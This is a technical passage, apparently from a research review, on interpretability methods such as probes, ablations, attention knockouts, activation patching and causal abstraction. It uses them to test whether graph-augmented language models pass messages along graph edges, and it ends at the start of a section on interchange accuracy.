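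The components should also be equal in size. If a graph consists of a clique of three nodes and a clique of five, every node has degree two in the first and four in the second. A model could then answer every connectivity question correctly by checking whether the two nodes have the same degree.

Two separate rings of equal size avoid all these problems. Every node has two neighbours, so degree doesn't help predict whether two nodes are connected. Each graph contains both connected and unconnected pairs, and rings of 20 nodes provide connected pairs at every distance from one to ten hops. Rings also suit the test of reach by depth, which cliques can't support because all their connected pairs are one hop apart.

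Another approach is to edit a graph and check whether the model's answers change only when they should. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, did this for minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect all nodes of a graph. Attaching a group of new nodes to a graph by a single edge can't change which of the original edges belong to the tree, so an exact algorithm would give the same answers for those edges. But when they attached 64 new nodes to 64-node graphs that a graph transformer had solved perfectly, its answer for at least one original edge changed in 53% to 66% of cases.

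Training the model to ignore such additions reduced wrongly changed answers on 16-node graphs from 2.9% of cases to between 0.5% and 2.0%. But the model partly learned to ignore attached material whether or not it mattered. When Dong and Qin attached material by two edges in a way that changed the tree, the model's response rate fell from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%. A test that changed the tree only by lowering an edge's weight would have missed this, since the response rate for those edits stayed near 99.5%.

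For connectivity, a matching pair of edits is easy to make. Attaching a small cluster to B in the five-node graph leaves A and D unconnected. If the cluster is also joined to D, A and D become connected. The edited graphs differ by one edge, so a model that responds only to how much was added should give the same answer for both.

Even well-chosen graphs can't expose a shortcut that gives correct answers. *MINAR* (2026) describes a method for finding the parts of a network that produce its answers, and applies it to a graph neural network trained to predict both shortest-path distances and reachability. To predict reachability, the network multiplied its own distance estimate by a negative weight and compared the result with a fixed threshold, rather than running a separate search. A circuit of 11 of the network's 18,432 connections was enough for 98.3% accuracy on reachability. Testing on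 a large set of unfamiliar graphs had not revealed this shortcut. The Graph Transformer Language Model could use its shortest-path bias in the same way.

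## Probing internal states for neighbourhood information

A probe can show that a node's internal state contains information about the node's neighbours and at which layer this information appears, but not that the model uses it. In models with structural bias, a successful probe isn't evidence of learning either, because the heads mix neighbours' content together before training.

### What to decode, and when it should appear

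A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states while the model stays fixed. Three probe targets are relevant to message passing. The average of the neighbours' features should become readable after one round of averaging, and a node's degree also requires only one hop. The set of nodes within k hops is the most useful target, because algorithms differ in how fast this set grows.

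Suppose each node in the five-node graph (with edges A–B, B–C and D–E) has a random letter as its text, and the probe reads the state at C. If the strong claim is true, B's letter becomes readable after the first round and A's only after the second. If both become readable in the same layer, a head has probably read A's letter directly from A. A 16-layer model could perform one round in layer 4 and the next in layer 9, so the strong claim predicts the order in which the letters become readable, but not the exact layers.

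The letters should be random and the edges should change from example to example, so that a probe can't predict a neighbour's letter from the node's own text.

### Control tasks and selectivity

High accuracy can come from the probe instead of the states. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. These are their results (%) for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

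| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The second task is close to finding edges, because the probe has to pick the word that a given word grammatically attaches to. The neural network did this more accurately than the bilinear probe, which compares two words through a single learned matrix. But the network learned random links slightly better than real ones.

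Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers, which matters for predictions about the layer at which information appears. The linear probe for parts of speech fell in accuracy from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

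Suppose every example uses the same graph, with nodes A to E, and a probe predicts from a node's state whether A is at most two hops away. The answer is yes for A, B and C, and no for D and E. A probe that can identify only the node's letter gets 100% by memorising five answers. If the control task assigns arbitrary labels, such as yes for B and D and no for the rest, the probe gets 100% again. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 0, so the high accuracy is no evidence that the states contain neighbourhood information.

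Suppose the edges change between examples and half the answers are yes. Memorising letters gives only 50%, so a probe that reaches 90% on new graphs must be using some information about the edges. But the probe could still get 100% on a control task with one fixed label per letter, which would make selectivity −10. A better control here shuffles the real labels among the examples, so control accuracy is about 50% and selectivity about 40.

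*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with words. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. Other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. The paper questions the assumption that a model's states can't contain the information needed to predict random labels.

A control should therefore hold fixed whatever a probe might use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well by recognising positions. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it. For graphs, one could shuffle labels among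 nodes of the same degree.

A neighbour average is a number, so a probe that predicts it should be scored by error instead of accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, divides the error on real targets by the error on shuffled ones and subtracts the result from 1. An error of 0.2 on real targets and 0.8 on shuffled ones would give a score of 0.75.

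### A probe on the raw input

A probe may also succeed because the answer is easy to compute from the model's input. *Represented but misread* (2026) looked for information about a text's authorship in language models' internal states. It compared its probes with classifiers that received only character or word patterns, 14 surface statistics, or the average of the input vectors before any processing. It also kept whole groups of related texts out of training. The equivalent for graphs is to test the probe on graphs that were not in its training data.

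The Graph Transformer Language Model takes structural biases as input along with the text. A flexible probe could use the random-walk probabilities alone to work out which nodes are within k hops of each other. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. A simple probe avoids some of this problem, but its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model might store it in a form the probe can't read.

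### Neighbour information before training

Because Vajda starts the Graph Transformer Language Model's bias parameters at random values, even untrained heads weight neighbours differently from other nodes, and a small difference is enough for a probe. Suppose all content scores are equal, and one untrained head has a bias of 0.5 at distance 1 and 0 elsewhere. In the five-node graph, C then gives B a weight of 0.292 and every other node, including itself, 0.177. A second head with no biases gives every node 0.2. If both heads move the same information, subtracting 0.885 times the second output from the first leaves

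$$0.115\,v_B$$

where $v_B$ is B's value vector. A linear probe can perform this subtraction and read B's letter, although neither head has learned anything about graphs.

The distance table also has a separate random number for distance 2, so A's letter may be readable at C in the first layer too. This makes the predicted order hard to test in this model, because some heads could pass messages step by step while others reveal distant letters early. In a model that allows attention only between neighbours, however, content can move at most one hop per layer, so even random weights can produce the pattern that the strong claim predicts.

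Probes therefore need the same untrained baseline as attention maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for interpretability methods in general. In one demonstration, a probe on a language model with entirely random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. For the Graph Transformer Language Model, randomising only the biases separates the effect of graph training from that of language training.

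If the attention biases are computed from a shuffled graph, a probe should recover the neighbours in that graph instead of the real ones. If it can still recover the real neighbours, the information must come from the text.

Neighbour information can also appear in language models without graph training. GaLA, the method from *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, needs at most a one-time calibration of its distance biases. A probe might well find more neighbour information with these biases, even though the model would not have learned an algorithm. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) found that when plain language models read a graph as text, most of their attention goes to a sink or to neighbours mentioned earlier. Probing studies therefore need the pretrained model as a baseline even when no structural bias is added.

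### Graphs inferred from example walks

Language models can also form graph-shaped internal states without being given the graph. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a sequence of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. After about a thousand words, the model put roughly 90% of its probability on valid next words.

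The model's states for each word, averaged over recent occurrences, formed a recognisable grid when plotted along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. When the days of the week were placed on a ring in a new order, their usual order still dominated the first two components, but the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

To measure the match without a plot, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring nodes:

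$$E = \sum_{(i,j)\in \text{edges}} \lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Plain message passing lowers the energy. In the averaging example that starts with 6 at A, it falls from 36 to 5 after one round and to about 1.1 after two. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the graph's structure and then uses it to make predictions.

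In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation. In an induction circuit, previous-token heads copy information from each word into the position after it, and induction heads use this to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". Any step that has already appeared in a random walk remains valid, so the model can predict a valid step without a map of the grid.

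Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Removing 32 random other heads left it at about 0.85. Removing the previous-token heads also eliminated the grid in the states, but removing the induction heads did not, so a clear grid is not enough for accurate predictions.

To explain the grid, Arditi gave 16 nodes random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single round of message passing, with no training, the principal components showed a clear grid. The language model may do less than a full round, mixing each occurrence of a word with only one neighbour, the word before it. The average over all neighbours would then appear only when the researcher averages the word's states. In support of this, individual states tended to lie between the average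 for the current word and the average for the previous one. Researchers can avoid mistaking their own averaging for the model's by probing single states.

One problem with this explanation is that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, while the grid appears late. A theory by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, may help explain this delay. They prove that each word's states settle as the text gets longer, and that successive layers then make neighbours' states more similar by repeated averaging, which is closer to message passing over several rounds. However, they assume a suitable form of attention instead of deriving it. In real models, their assumptions accounted for more than 70% of attention connections.

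*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) argues that copying can't be the whole explanation. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the model's states, in orthogonal subspaces. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies transitions at the same time. But principal components are always orthogonal, and neighbour mixing over both sets of edges might also produce both shapes. Applying Arditi's single step to the combined graph would test this. Their normalised energy measure rose slightly with more text, from 0.785 to 0.828 (±0.076), although their hypothesis predicts a fall.

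They also inserted late-layer states from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. This raised the scores of grid neighbours, including pairs that never appeared together in the ring prompt. That result doesn't rule out copying, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, and the inserted state may already have contained the prediction.

### Readable but unused information

Park and colleagues tested whether models use the graph-shaped states, whatever produces them, by changing the current word's first two principal components to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases on the grid, compared with 17% without the change. The components therefore influence the predicted next word but don't fully determine it. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also reports that removing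 the subspaces that contain the graph affects the prediction of neighbours.

The same states seem much less useful for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call information "inert" if a probe can decode it but it does not affect the response. They tested four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, the models often failed to name a valid next word, even though their states reflected the graph about as well as when they continued the walk directly.

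In another task, the models had to infer a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, from examples. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%, but some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. In the path-finding model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the extra chains were likewise readable but made no difference on short paths.

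Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a particular piece of information by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the model's states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses by projecting the states onto the remaining space.
3. Train a new probe and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.
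4. Run the rest of the model on the altered states and measure its performance.

Any large change to the states can reduce performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a further control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final part. If performance doesn't recover, the procedure has removed other useful information too.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. These are the results (%) for four properties:

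| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

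The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the layer tested. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. The last row shows why the random control matters. To erase the type of grammatical link, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's states, and removing as many random directions was almost as harmful.

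In the five-node graph, the same method could test whether A's letter reaches C through B. After the first round, one would remove the directions at B's position that encode A's letter, while leaving A's position unchanged. If the model relays the letter through B, a probe at C should no longer find it after the second round, and answers that depend on the letter should get worse. Removing random directions at B should have much less effect. If C still receives the letter, the model has another route, such as reading it directly from A, or B's state contains the letter in a form that linear probes can't detect.

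## Ablating and patching heads to see whether their messages are used

If a model's answers depend on messages between nodes, stopping those messages should change the answers. Researchers test this by overwriting part of the model while it runs. They can remove a whole head, block attention between two nodes, copy in an internal state from a run on another graph, or change only what one head passes to another. These interventions provide much stronger evidence than an attention map or a probe, but an important head can still look unimportant, usually because other parts of the model compensate for the change.

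### Removing a head

An ablation overwrites a head's output and leaves the input alone. Removing graph tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did, instead changes what every head receives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe three kinds of ablation:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset.
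- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input.

The choice of replacement value matters because later layers have adapted to the head's usual output. Suppose one entry of that output is 11 when an edge joins B and C, and 9 when none does. Zero ablation removes the information about the edge, but it also gives later layers a value far from those in training, so the model may answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the edge. Mean ablation sets the entry to 10, which removes the information and little else. Resampling takes the entry from a run on another graph, so it is 9 or 11, both of which the head normally produces. But if the other graph also has the edge, the entry doesn't change, so one has to average over many replacements or choose a graph without the edge.

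### Heads that compensate

Removing a head that matters may have little effect because later heads compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed this in a language model with 7 billion parameters that completed factual statements. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred answer. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it had never been trained with parts missing.

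Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation for single heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded the missing head's effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda give 70% as one estimate of how much of a removed head's effect later parts of the model make up for. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the right answer's score lowers that score by only 0.6. If the right answer was ahead by 1, accuracy doesn't change, so an ablation study should report scores as well as accuracy. Comparing a head's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing it can reveal compensation. McGrath and colleagues made this comparison for whole layers and found that the direct contribution was larger than the effect of removal for most prompts and layers.

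The Graph Transformer Language Model solved reachability almost as well with any one of its three biases removed, so heads that rely on different biases could probably compensate for one another.

### Heads that matched known gene regulation

Kendiukhov (2026) seems to show that the heads whose attention best matches a known graph can be the most dispensable. The paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The version tested has 18 layers of 18 heads. The known graph was TRRUST, a database of regulatory genes and the genes they control, which the model doesn't receive as input.

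Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention recovered the links in TRRUST. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The five best heads scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and the average was 0.58. Kendiukhov then set heads to zero and measured how well the remaining attention predicted which genes respond when experimenters suppress a given gene:

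| Heads removed | AUROC for predicting responses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches to TRRUST | 0.704 |
| 10 best matches | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Only the random removal caused a significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important causally than random ones.

The comparison with random heads is weak, though. The drop was only 0.007, and removing 50 random heads lowered the score by 0.0002, which was not significant. The outcome measure is a bigger problem. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, and Kendiukhov seems to have computed the ablation scores from that layer too. If so, removing heads in later layers could not have affected the result, because information moves only forwards through the layers. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly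 the baseline when Kendiukhov removed every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward network in layer 15. Attention matched TRRUST best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have been in layers that could not affect the score.

Removing top-ranked heads also changed the model's output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov reports this to show that the ablations disturbed the model. But it also means that these heads mattered for the model's predictions, even though they were dispensable for the chosen measure.

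The study gives better evidence that the attention scores added nothing useful. A gene's variance alone predicted responses with an AUROC of 0.881, and adding attention scores to simple features like this one didn't improve the prediction. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control to show that its tests could detect real regulation if the model had learned it.

For a graph-augmented model, the outcome measured should be the model's answer to a question about the graph. The random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers as the selected heads, as in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), so that a difference between early and late layers isn't mistaken for a difference between kinds of head.

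### Blocking attention between two nodes

Removing a head stops everything it moves. To stop a single message, an attention knockout sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weight becomes exactly zero. If nodes have several tokens, the knockout must cover every pair made of one token from each node. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) applies knockouts to a sliding window of layers, mainly on examples that the model already solves, because a change in an already wrong answer is hard to interpret.

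Message passing makes detailed predictions here. Suppose a path leads from A through B to C, and the model has to report A's letter at C's position. If the model relays the letter, B might take it from A in layer 4 and C might take it from B in layer 9. Alternatively, C might read it directly from A in layer 4. The two methods predict these answers:

| Blocked attention | Relay through B | Direct reading |
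|---|---|---|
| B reading A, layer 4 | wrong | right |
| B reading A, layer 9 | right | right |
| C reading B, layer 4 | right | right |
| C reading B, layer 9 | wrong | right |
| C reading A, all layers | right | wrong |

C is connected to the rest of the path only by its edge with B, so blocking that edge should break a relay. Just as important, blocking the first edge should matter in an earlier layer than blocking the second, and on longer paths blocking each further edge should matter in a later layer still.

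Blocking a route in only one layer can fail to reveal a message that several layers can carry. *VLA-Trace* (2026) therefore also blocks a route in all layers, which tests whether the model depends on that route at all. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks routes in windows of four layers and, as a control, blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers.

Such controls are necessary because the softmax gives the blocked weight to other positions. In the averaging example, if C holds 6 and B holds 0, C's next value is 3. With B blocked, C's next value is 6 because its weight on itself doubles, even though B contributed 0 to the sum. Blocking an irrelevant node with a similar weight shows how much of an effect comes from this redistribution.

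A knockout also leaves indirect routes open. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped a model's last position from reading the question, and notes that the question's content could still reach it through the tokens in between. In a graph-augmented model, D might read B and pass the letter on to C, although no edge joins D to either of them. To test for this, one can also block every route into C from outside. If the model then answers wrongly, but still answers correctly when only B is blocked, information reaches C without following the edges.

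For Vajda's connectivity task, the test suggested earlier removes only the biases among the lettered nodes. A stricter knockout would block all attention between different lettered nodes in every layer and leave the prompt node's biases intact. If the answer stays at yes, but deleting an edge and recomputing the biases changes it to no, the model doesn't need messages between the lettered nodes.

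### Patching between two graphs

Activation patching needs two runs of the model. The clean run uses a graph for which the model gives the right answer, and the corrupted run uses a graph with one relevant change. If the question is whether A and C are connected, the clean graph could contain the edge B–C and the corrupted graph could lack it. One saves a state from the clean run, inserts it at the same place in the corrupted run, and measures how far the output moves back:

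$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The output could be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the output, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1.

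The two inputs should differ only in the feature under study. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends keeping the prompt's form, length and tokenisation the same, since other differences would become part of the measured effect. Deleting an edge from a written list shortens the prompt, so replacing B–C with B–D is better. In a model that receives edges only through structural bias, changing the edges leaves the text the same.

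In models with structural bias, patching B's state can give zero recovery even if the model normally passes messages. If one copies that state from the clean run into a run on the graph without the B–C edge, the later heads still receive biases computed from the corrupted graph, so they may not deliver B's message to C. One should instead patch the biases themselves, giving a single layer or head the values from the clean graph.

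Patching also finds only the parts of a model that respond to the chosen difference. A head that brings A's letter to B does the same thing whether or not the edge B–C exists, so patching between two graphs that differ in that edge won't find it. To trace the letter, one would keep the graph fixed and change the letter at A. If the model relays the letter, patching A alone in the early layers should restore the clean answer. After the first round, patching B should restore it instead, and after the second, patching C should. Patching an unrelated node, such as E, provides the kind of control that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends.

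As with knockouts, the evidence for message passing is where recovery first appears and how it moves. High recovery at C in a late layer is not enough, because that state already contains the result of everything before it. Patching it would work equally well if C had read the letter directly from A.

### Effects that don't add up

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which inserts clean states into a corrupted run, from noising, which inserts corrupted states into a clean run. The two can give opposite impressions of whether a route matters. Suppose two routes join A and C, one through B and one through F, and the corrupted graph lacks both. Restoring either route is enough to connect A and C, so both look important under denoising. Noising one route leaves the other intact, so each looks unnecessary.

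*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the two effects, called the interaction. In the example above, denoising a head raised the output from −2 to 1, an effect of 3. If noising the same head lowers the clean output only from 4 to 3.5, an effect of 0.5, the interaction is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The head contributes much less when the rest of the model also runs on the clean input.

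This happens in real models. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence that mentions John and Mary and then has John give something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". One head that copies the right name had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.575) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.294). Other heads, which detect that John's name is repeated, had almost no denoising effect and were detectable only by noising. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss an entire stage of an algorithm.

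The problem is smaller when the two inputs are similar. For prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, GPT-2's heads ranked almost identically in the two directions (correlation 0.996). When all the names changed, the correlation fell to 0.15 in a larger GPT-2 model. This is a reason to use graphs that differ by one edge. But if that edge is the only link between two groups of ten nodes, removing it changes the structural biases for all 100 pairs with one node in each group, so the inputs may be less similar than they look.

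Groups of heads also interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for the name task, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit increased the lead while the circuit was intact but reduced it once the circuit was gone. Kendiukhov also found in single-cell models that separate effects often did not add up to the joint effect. One therefore cannot reliably predict the effect of removing every head that follows the edges by adding up the effects of single heads.

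This difficulty often doesn't arise in hand-built models. The interactions were essentially zero in 99 of 129 transformers compiled with *Tracr*, so a patching method that works on a compiled neighbour-averaging head may still fail on a trained one.

### Misleading patches of subspaces

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of a state to show that the direction represents a particular fact. Such a patch can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is 1 if an edge exists and −1 if it doesn't, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.

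If we now patch the direction that points equally along both entries, the result is different. The clean state is (1, 0) and the corrupted state is (−1, 0), so copying the clean value along this direction adds 1 to both entries of the corrupted state, which gives (0, 1). The second entry is never 1 in a normal run, and this new value makes the later layers change the answer. The patch has switched on a dormant route, which makes it look as if the model had used the information about the edge.

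Patching the whole state reveals the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and has no effect. Any subspace patch that works better than a patch of the full state is therefore suspect. The mistake is especially likely when researchers find directions by searching for the largest change in the answer. Principal components, like those in the experiment with words on a grid, are safer because they are directions in which the states vary in normal runs.

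### Patching a single path

Path patching changes only what one component sends to another, whereas ordinary patching affects everything that comes after the patched state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines its effect as the difference between the normal output and the output when only that connection carries a replacement value.

The most direct test of a relay changes only what one head passes to another. Suppose a head in layer 4 brings A's letter to B, and a head in layer 9 moves information from B to C. The experimenter replaces the layer 4 head's output with its output for a different letter, but only in the input to the layer 9 head. If the answer changes to the new letter, the layer 9 head passed on what the layer 4 head delivered. If the answer changes only when the replacement travels by other paths, the letter reached the output by another route.

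We can further split the second head's input into what it uses for queries, keys and values. A relay requires the letter to travel through the values. If the replacement matters only through the keys, the first head's output affects only where the second head reads from. A model might find the next node in a chain of references this way, but the first head isn't passing on a message.

The number of paths is a practical obstacle. With 16 layers of 32 heads, the Graph Transformer Language Model has 122,880 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three possible connections. Some automated methods start from the output and discard connections whose replacement has little effect, while others estimate all the effects at once from gradients.

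The weights can also narrow the search for heads to test. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores every pair of components by how well the directions one writes to match the directions the other reads from. Ablating one group of closely coupled heads removed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy from its prompt. These scores identify which heads could communicate, but not which ones do so on a given input. The scores also could not show what training changed in Vajda's clique experiment, because Llama's weights were frozen and the scores would stay the same.

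### A check on networks that do pass messages

Circuit-finding methods can be tested on graph neural networks, where the architecture guarantees message passing. *MINAR* does this with a two-layer network trained to find shortest distances from a source node. The matching classical algorithm is Bellman-Ford, in which every node, in each round, takes each neighbour's current distance, adds the length of the edge between them, and keeps the smallest result. If A is the source, edge A–B has length 2 and edge B–C has length 3, then B gets the value 2 in the first round and C gets 5 in the second.

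The corrupted input has the same nodes and edges as the clean one, but with every edge length set to zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes swapped. *MINAR* then uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between neurons contributes to the change in output, and joins the highest-scoring connections into paths from input to output.

The result was a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240, the same minimal circuit that theory predicted. The circuit alone had an error of 0.055 on graphs much larger than those in training, compared with 0.058 for the full network. Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,871. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary, which few studies of language models have shown so clearly.

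This was an easy test, however. Training had penalised large weights, and choosing the connections with the largest weights found the same circuit without patching. A network trained on seven algorithms at once, with 99,712 connections in its shared part, was a harder test. There, choosing by weight did worse on most tasks, but a simple gradient score often beat the approximations to patching. The network was only 36% accurate at depth-first search on the test graphs, so a circuit that reproduces its behaviour on that task reproduces many wrong answers.

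*MINAR* also leaves open whether attention heads in a language model send messages along the graph's edges. Its network can only send messages along edges, and its scores are averages over all nodes, so they identify the neurons that compute a message but not the edges that carry it.

One could use the same small network to calibrate tests of the route, because the correct results are known in advance. One could block B's message to C in the second round, or change A's starting value and check that recovery moves from A to B to C. Success would not show that a method can handle compensation, since a network that needs only ten connections may have no backups.

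## Checking a head against the algorithm step by step

A model carries out an algorithm if its internal states correspond to the algorithm's intermediate results and changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching result. Correct answers are not enough to show this, because different algorithms can produce the same output. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050. But adding 10 to the first program's running total after fifty steps changes its output to 5,060, while the second program has no running total to change.

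Blocking attention or patching a state can show that a model's answer depends on that attention or state. To identify the algorithm the model uses, a researcher also has to work out what a candidate algorithm would do after the same change and check whether the model does it.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and assigns a separate group of the network's neurons to each variable, with a leftover group for neurons that belong to none. For each variable, a rule translates the activity of its neurons into a value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

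For message passing, a variable could be "the letters that B has collected after one round". The matching neurons would be the entries of the vector at B's position after some layer. Many slightly different vectors would correspond to the same value, such as "A, B and C".

The basic test is an interchange intervention, which copies the values of the neurons for one variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patching" as another name for this operation. Causal abstraction adds an algorithm that predicts the result of each patch.

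Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results:

| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | yes | no | false |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | no | yes | false |
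| Base with the first result from the source | no | no | true |

Both inputs give "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. Copying the source's final answer can't produce "true", so that output is good evidence that the network stores the two comparisons separately. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way. Three shapes in four places make 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The network's output matched the algorithm's for every combination.

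An ablation gives less information. As Geiger and colleagues note, it can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

### A swap on the path A–B–C

The averaging procedure from the five-node example, with 6 at A and 0 elsewhere, shows what to expect from message passing. Let the base be the graph with the path A–B–C, and let the source be the same graph without the edge A–B. After the first round, replace B's state in the base with its state in the source:

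| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, after round one | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Source, after round one | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, after round two, no swap | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Base, after round two, B swapped | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

C falls from 1 to 0 because B no longer has anything from A to pass on. A model that looks up connections in its structural biases would not show this drop. The biases still come from the base graph, so a head at C can still read A's position directly through the bias for nodes two hops apart.

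The reverse swap is even more informative. If the base lacks the edge A–B and B's state comes from the intact path, message passing predicts that C rises from 0 to 1, although C can't reach A in the base. Damage to a model can easily destroy a correct answer, but it is unlikely to produce this particular wrong one.

The first swap leaves the edge A–B in place, so A sends its value to B again in round two. B passes it on in round three, and C rises to 0.5. A 16-layer model that passes messages could therefore recover from a single swap and still answer correctly. The researcher must either compare the model with the algorithm over the same number of rounds or keep B's replaced state fixed in every later layer.

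Vajda's connectivity task requires a further change. The lettered nodes have no access to the question, so a message-passing solution would have each node collect the letters of all the nodes it can reach. The prompt node would then look for one letter of the question in the other node's collection. Removing the edge A–B from the source takes A's letter away from B, but B still has C's letter and passes it to A. The prompt node could then find C's letter in A's collection and correctly answer "yes". To break both routes, the source should be a graph in which B has no edges.

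### Interchange accuracy

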